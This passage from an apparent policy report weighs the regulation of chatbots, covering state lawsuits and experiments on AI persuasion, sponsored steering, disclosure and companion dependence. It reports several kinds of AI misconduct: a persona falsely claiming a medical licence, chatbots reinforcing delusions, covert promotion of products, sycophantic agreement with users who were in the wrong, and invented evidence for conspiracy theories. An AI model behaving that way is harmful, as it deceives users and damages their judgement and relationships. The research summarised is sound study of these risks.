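Plaintiffs won their biggest victories against social media companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, Meta knew they were not. A judge added $567 million in August. That same month, Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children.

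The Los Angeles jury blamed the design of the platforms, not the posts on them. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, because the company's model also generates the text. For the same reason, though, the company cannot blame another user for that text.

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It accused Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Pennsylvania's suit, filed in May, supports the critics' case particularly well because it relies on the state's existing law against practising medicine without a licence, so it did not need a chatbot statute. According to the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that a character called "Emilie" offered psychiatric assessments, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence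 and supplied a false licence number.

Lawsuits can also change products before any verdict. By early 2026, with suits pending, both Character.AI and Meta had barred minors from their AI characters. ITIF dislikes this outcome in the GUARD Act, and the companies reached it without a public debate or a vote.

OpenAI faces the most litigation. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its law, sued in August 2025, and dozens of other private suits are pending. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). British Columbia sued in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their suits on Florida's complaint and legislators to learn from it which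 problems might need statutes.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also ask a lot of consumer protection law by seeking to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

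OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers released in August. All the allegations may predate that version. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. According to OpenAI, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average that low is reassuring about most teenagers, but not about the few who spend hours.

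### Delay, causation and small losses

Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother's case ended nearly two years later in a settlement that set no precedent. During that time, millions of other people used similar products. The prospect of liability can still deter companies, but only if they expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. If one victim in fifty sues and wins, and the company pays each winner exactly what they lost, it pays for 2% of the total harm.

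Suicide is especially hard to litigate. Courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death, though they make exceptions. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot was often unwell before the conversation began, and OpenAI will probably argue in the state cases that this was so. Even with a full transcript, the jury must decide what the user would have done without the chatbot.

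Consumer protection law lets states avoid much of this difficulty. They can seek penalties by proving that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. But a law against deception mainly punishes false claims, so a company that made no claims about safety and warned plainly that its companion chatbot might be habit-forming would have a much better defence, even if the product were just as dangerous.

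Lawsuits are least effective against small losses spread across many people. The divorced man who spent €720 on a companion could not cover a lawyer's fees with anything he might win, and he may not think he has a grievance. Many companion apps also come from companies too small or too distant to be worth suing. American Action Forum counted 337 companion apps earning revenue worldwide in 2025, 128 of them released that year.

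Ordinary liability also does not remove the vagueness that critics find in the new laws. ITIF objects to a "duty of care" for online platforms because companies cannot tell what it requires. But negligence law also rests on a duty of care, and a jury decides what that duty required after someone has been hurt. Parts of New York's list of twelve unsafe features are vague, but developers can at least read the list before they release a product.

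### Congress, the president and the states

Companies complain that different rules in every state raise their costs, and many want a federal law that overrides those rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When the idea returned that autumn, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

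In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order also asked for legislation that would override state laws but spare those protecting children. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported at the end of October that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, while states kept passing laws despite the president's warnings.

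A congressional override that removed only special AI statutes would leave roughly the system the critics recommend. If it also covered state negligence and consumer protection law, it could end the cases against OpenAI, since the eight states rely on general consumer statutes. Critics who want to rely on ordinary law would therefore need Congress to exempt that law expressly.

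## Do chatbots persuade by bypassing judgement or by informing it?

The free speech case against chatbot laws assumes that people weigh what a chatbot tells them, as they would a leaflet. The rules on subliminal messages and children's advertising exist because some influence bypasses people's judgement. Whether conversational AI informs judgement or bypasses it is largely a question of fact, and researchers have now tested it on tens of thousands of people.

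A chatbot can persuade by informing someone's judgement or bypassing it, but also by deceiving them or relying on their trust. Suppose a chatbot persuades a tenant to support a cap on rents. If it gives her three accurate facts and she changes her mind, it has informed her judgement. A slogan shown too briefly for her to see would bypass it. If the chatbot invents one of the facts, it deceives her, and she may reason well but still reach a conclusion she would otherwise have rejected. And if it has advised her well for months about her boiler and her divorce, she may trust it enough to accept what it says about rents without checking, even though she could judge the claims herself.

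### Persuasion by weight of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rate the statement again. They instructed each model to argue for one side. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved about 9 points towards that side on average. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

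The researchers gave the models different instructions. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of freely available models, and made a small one at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power to build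 a model added about 1.6 points.

Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this link by comparing AI with people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more.

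The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but their sense that it understood them fell by only about half as much.

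Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a similar pattern with real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They randomly assigned people to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those of most video adverts. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any.

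On this evidence, chatbots change political opinions mainly by giving people things to consider. But an argument with 37 claims may also work because nobody has time to question them all. The debater experiments cannot show whether each claim persuades a little, whether a long list is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. People who use that last shortcut are still exercising judgement, though of a weaker kind.

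There is some evidence against the idea that the AI persuaded people through a mental shortcut. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster, so if the AI had relied on a shortcut, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it didn't. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

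### How much personal details help

Many people fear that a chatbot will use what it knows about someone to find their weak spots. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm this. In the study, 900 Americans debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. The odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated a GPT-4 that had these details than when they debated a person who did not.

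The original article also reported that GPT-4 persuaded significantly better with the details than without them. The researchers withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* in September 2026, after a recalculation showed that chance could plausibly explain the difference. In much larger experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added about 0.4 points, and that no method added more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

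These results are reassuring about political campaigns that know a voter's age and party, but less so about companion chatbots, which may know that a user's children rarely call. None of the experiments gave the AI anything close to what a user might confide in a chatbot over a year.

### False claims that listeners cannot check

Chatbots are less accurate when they argue from many facts. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims overall were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The training that made models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate.

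The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on elections, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot that needs 25 facts to support a weak case will probably run out of good ones.

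However, listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. In the debater experiments, the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as closely as true ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot.

False claims add more to a chatbot's persuasiveness when the conclusion is itself false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The researchers then repeated the experiment but told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theory worked about as well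 as before, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6 points.

The two results are probably compatible. A chatbot can find accurate arguments on both sides of most political questions, so making up false ones adds little. It can find fewer accurate arguments for a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the government faked the moon landing. Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o sometimes argued against the theory when it had to be accurate. But even when it argued as instructed, its effect was about a third smaller than without the accuracy requirement.

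The remaining effect shows that true statements can mislead too, if a speaker selects them to suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker checking such a conversation claim by claim may find nothing wrong. But after another conversation in which the false claims were rebutted, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

A false claim that listeners cannot check wrongs them without bypassing their judgement. The tenant in the example understands the invented fact and gives it sensible weight, and she is mistaken only because the chatbot misinformed her. Consumer law already covers such claims when a seller makes them, but usually not when a political campaign does, and American courts protect many false statements about politics. Deception by a persuasive AI is therefore easier to punish in advertising a product than in campaigning for votes.

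Companies can do a good deal to prevent chatbots from using false claims to persuade people. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The share was 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Petitions, donations and purchases

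People who change their opinion in a survey may not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

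Facts did not explain these effects. Telling the chatbot to argue from information about the issue was among the best techniques for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7. The effect on signing was greatest among people who already supported the cause. These conversations seem to have worked more by getting sympathetic people to act than by changing minds.

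Chatbots can also get people to give small sums to charity. In the last of the debater team's experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with an unrelated chat. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had once collected for the same charity, raised it by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

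The best evidence on shopping comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers invited 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and the readers expected to receive the one they chose. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest. Afterwards, the researchers asked the readers whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. In the table, anyone who noticed no favouritism scores zero for spotting the sponsored books.

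| How the reader chose | Picked a sponsored book | Average score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

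Conversation alone made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did about as well as the search page. The large effect came from instructing the chatbots to promote certain books. They rarely invented claims outright. The tactics most closely linked to success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this does not prove which tactics worked, but it suggests that personal details may matter more in shopping than in politics.

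The readers could see every word, and most of the words may have been true, but they could not see that the chatbot applied a more lenient standard to sponsored books. This deceived them about the chatbot rather than about the books. A law against false statements would cover little of this deception, because no statute requires a seller to praise every book equally. A law against hidden payment would cover more, though the labels in this experiment disclosed the payment and hardly helped.

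The harm was slight. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as the others did. Even after learning about the sponsorship, most of those who had kept a book stood by their choice. Someone steered the same way when choosing a loan or a pension might lose much more and take years to find out.

### What disclosure achieves

Lawmakers most often respond to this by requiring chatbots to say that they are AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points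 on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how much their support changed.

The debates with GPT-4 support the same conclusion. About three-quarters of the people who debated it realised it was an AI, and people who believed they were debating an AI tended to shift further towards their opponent's position. In the election experiments, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, the AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

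Earlier research is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But people's ratings of an argument may not match its effect on their opinions. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a 2019 field experiment that measured behaviour, in which purchases fell by more than 79.7% when a chatbot offering loan renewals disclosed early on that it was a machine. Customers then had little experience of capable chatbots, so that figure may be a poor guide to how customers would react now.

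Telling people about the AI's motive works better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a short warning before a political conversation that AI models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in opinion by about half. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which suggests they became more careful without rejecting everything a chatbot told them.

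This fits the theory of persuasion knowledge, because the warning, unlike an AI label, points to a motive. But the book buyers were also warned that the chatbot would promote some of the products, and more than half still chose a sponsored book. The researchers suspect that buyers noticed the label on a book but didn't doubt the chatbot's descriptions of it. A warning that the chatbot may play down the alternatives might work better, and would be cheap to test on shoppers.

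Warnings can also keep people from correcting their mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct common misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A strong warning on every conversation would probably make both good and bad advice less persuasive, so it makes sense for regulators to reserve such warnings for chatbots that have an undisclosed interest in the answer.

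### Trust built over months

Nearly all these experiments gave people only a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. A companion chatbot has much longer to gain a user's trust, and the law has traditionally treated trusted advisers differently from strangers. In English law, for example, a court may set aside a gift to someone the giver relied on for advice if their relationship does not explain the size of the gift. Judges do not require proof that the adviser lied, because trust can stop people from protecting their own interests.

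Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing this. They built a general assistant, paid American voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

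Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The hidden campaign mostly failed because it had too few opportunities to persuade. Four in ten users never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When it did come up, it typically took up only 54 words. Users who had more of these conversations did not change their views more. As with subliminal adverts, the secret version was much weaker than the open one.

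The persuasion was not entirely secret, either. Users in the hidden group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed users harder would probably lose more of them.

The result does not carry over to shopping, where the user raises the subject, for example by asking which mattress to buy. The political assistant lacked that opening. An earlier test on the same platform shows how much an assistant can change users' views once they are discussing the subject. In the third week, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to praise social media to some of them. Those users' views of social media became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

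It is less clear whether trust itself made people easier to persuade. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks. Hidden persuasion then moved users who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but chance could easily explain the gap. Costello and colleagues found a clearer pattern in their conspiracy experiments, where people who said they trusted AI more changed their beliefs further in both directions. Frequent users of AI, however, changed theirs less, perhaps because they had learned when to doubt it. They should have been easier to persuade if familiarity simply wore down people's defences.

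In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions of the AI had access to earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. Two ingredients of trust, how close users felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. Banning memory may therefore do less to prevent attachment than supporters of a ban expect. But the experiment did not test whether people who felt closer to the AI would also accept a bad recommendation from it.

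These experiments also haven't tested anyone like the divorced man who subscribed after three months of evening conversations. It is plausible that attachment to a chatbot lowers scrutiny, because attachment between people often does. But the evidence for chatbots consists of correlations and short trials, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to presume that every companion chatbot's advice is improper.

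### An experiment that could separate the routes

Researchers could answer much of this question with one field trial that separately varies a chatbot's accuracy, its personalisation and the length of its relationship with the user. To vary the length, they would randomly give some people a companion chatbot now and others the same chatbot in six months. Comparing a company's old and new customers would not work, because customers who stay for a year are mostly people who liked the product from the start.

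At the end of the six months, just after the second group had started using their chatbots, every chatbot would recommend one of two equally good kettles. Half of each group would be given accurate reasons, and the other half would be given reasons including one false claim that a quick search would expose. Half of the chatbots would use information they had about the user. The researchers would record which kettle people bought with their own money and whether they checked the claims, then correct any false claim and offer a refund.

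If chatbots persuade by informing people, false reasons should be less persuasive to those who check them, and long-standing users should be as likely to check as new users. If trust lowers scrutiny, long-standing users should check less often, and accurate reasons should lose some of their advantage over false ones. If personalisation matters only once a chatbot knows someone well, it should have little effect on new users and a larger effect on long-standing ones.

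Such a trial would need about 12,500 people, or roughly 3,100 in each of four groups. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting that six months of use shrinks the advantage of accurate reasons by five percentage points, assuming about half the users buy the recommended kettle. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited six times as many people for their 2025 experiments, though only for a few minutes each. Keeping people for six months would be expensive for a university, but companies that run companion chatbots already have the users.

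## Does use of companion chatbots cause dependence and harm, and in whom?

Before they set a limit, regulators of gambling machines and drugs can usually measure the dose, in pounds staked per hour or milligrams per day, and count the harm, such as money lost or fatal overdoses. They usually also have psychiatric criteria for diagnosing the disorder that heavy use can lead to, and surveys of who is most likely to develop it. Researchers have begun to measure how much people use companion chatbots, but they have much less evidence on the harm, how to diagnose a disorder, or who is most at risk.

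A claim of harm also needs a comparison. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call a companion harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be with no companion, or with one its maker had designed more responsibly. A companion chatbot might leave a widower less lonely than he would be without it, but lonelier than he would be with a version that encouraged him to ring his daughter. The case for a ban rests mainly on the comparison with no companion, while the case for a design limit, which leaves the product on sale, rests on the comparison with a better one.

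### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after either kind of chat. It did not change significantly after YouTube and rose by 5 points after doing nothing. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people in each after exclusions.

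In a larger trial, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about 6 points on average after a chat, but it also declined over the week in both groups, perhaps because people liked the daily check-in. Users averaged 36.6 points before their chats, in much the same range as the control group. The relief therefore seems to have worn off by the next day, though users may still have valued it.

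Another experiment, with 1,381 people, helps to explain the relief. All the participants talked to GPT-4, which had different instructions for each group. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a version that only did sums, unit conversions and grammar made no difference. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and this accounted for most of its advantage. Warmth, which regulators would find hard to limit, therefore produces most of the benefit.

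In a longer trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026). But with about 90 people in each group, the trial would usually have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and larger trials have mostly found effects smaller than that.

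### Wanting more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel drawn to a machine that he no longer enjoys. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the start of this split among 2,028 British adults. They adjusted the internal workings of one AI model to make five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user's life. The researchers assigned each participant to discuss either personal matters or politics with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

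At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness rose in every group over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

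When Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals, they found that about 23% liked the AI less as the month went on but felt sadder at parting from it, which they treat as a sign that dependence is forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also personal, it was one more for every 11.

This is the best experimental evidence that a design choice affects attachment, but it does not show emotional dependence. The researchers ended everyone's access, so the trial could not show who would have struggled to stop. The relationship-seeking versions also had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or anxiety. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 people who used the AI only once suggests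 that this gap arose because the political conversations improved emotional health, while the personal ones had no effect. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to that single-use group.

The trial also lets regulators treat warmth as something like a dose, though unlike with most drugs, the highest dose did not have the strongest effect. People became most attached to the moderately warm version, while the warmest put them off. The researchers also scored 100 existing models for warmth and found that a typical model released in 2025 was a little below the level at which attachment peaked. A rule that banned only extreme warmth would therefore leave the level that produces the most attachment legal, and might push companies towards it.

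### Agreement that feels like good advice

Some harm may come from what a chatbot says about other people. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

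They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either an agreeable chatbot or a critical one. Those who got the agreeable chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may reflect the critical chatbot changing people's minds. The "dependence" in the title means trust and an intention to return after one conversation, which are also normal responses to good service.

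Even so, the finding matters for regulation because a chatbot's advice may harm someone other than the user. If a man decides after talking to a chatbot that he owes his sister no apology, some of the harm falls on her, so Mill's objection to protecting people from themselves does not apply. A regulator who relied on users' reports would probably miss this harm, because the sister is not a user and the man is unlikely to complain about advice he thinks was good.

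### Time with chatbots and time with people

A companion chatbot could also do harm by taking up time that its user would otherwise spend with people. A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), seems to support this. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent longer on it each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

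But the researchers did not assign those extra minutes, so something else could have caused both the longer use and the loneliness. A woman whose marriage broke up in the second week, for example, might talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. The researchers did assign the type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the type of topic, but these made only small differences. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on any topic they liked, but also slightly less dependent. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Average dependence across the sample was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

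In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty such services on their computers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people face to face. Among the 442 participants who answered a final survey, the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI. Mood and wider well-being did not change.

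This is good evidence that AI displaces some human contact, though the participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. It is much weaker evidence against companion chatbots, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. If AI causes loneliness by replacing exchanges like these, a law confined to companion chatbots would miss much of the problem, and few legislators would want to stop people asking ChatGPT practical questions.

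Studies that follow companion users over time cover people closer to those legislators worry about, but are worse at separating cause from effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Through these two links, each additional standard deviation of use was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference too small for anyone to notice. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot use came first. The most intensive users were also less likely to answer that survey, so the results leave out many of the people most relevant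 to the question.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, reports a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Lonely people probably turn to chatbots, but it remains unclear whether chatbots then make them lonelier.

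The evidence on teenagers is more limited, although most of the new laws are about them. All the trials described here recruited adults. Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. That study covered AI in general, so it is weak evidence about companion chatbots in particular. In the French survey described earlier, most young companion users said they spent more time on companions than they would like. This suggests that they have trouble cutting down, but does not show whether the extra time harmed them.

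### Suicidal thoughts and delusions

Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. According to the review that describes the word-game trial, 90% of the students surveyed were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had left the app because it made things worse.

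The students' accounts deserve the same weight as those of the families now suing chatbot companies. Both come from people close to the event and depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the chatbot. A ban would have done terrible harm if the 30 students are right that Replika saved them, but so did leaving the products as they were if the families are right. Neither kind of testimony can show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

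OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures do not show how many of these people were distressed because of ChatGPT.

Delusions are even harder to study. In *Delusions by Design?* (2025), Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed publicly reported cases in which chatbots seemed to reinforce grandiose or paranoid beliefs. Sycophancy is a plausible explanation. If someone says the neighbours are sending them coded messages, a friend will probably look worried, but an agreeable chatbot may help to decode them. However, the illness might have developed anyway, and talking to a chatbot all night may be a symptom of mania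 as well as a cause. Researchers cannot ethically test this by exposing people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The American Psychiatric Association lists nine criteria for gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four within 12 months, and the gambling must also cause significant impairment or distress.

| Criterion for gambling disorder | Nearest equivalent with a companion chatbot |
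|---|---|
| Needs to stake more for the same excitement | Needs longer or more intense chats for the same comfort |
| Is restless or irritable when cutting down | Is upset when the app is unavailable |
| Has repeatedly failed to stop or cut back | The same |
| Is preoccupied with gambling | Thinks about the companion for much of the day |
| Often gambles when distressed | Often opens the app when distressed |
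| Returns another day to win back losses | None |
| Lies to hide the extent of gambling | Hides the relationship or the hours |
| Has risked or lost a relationship, job or education | The same |
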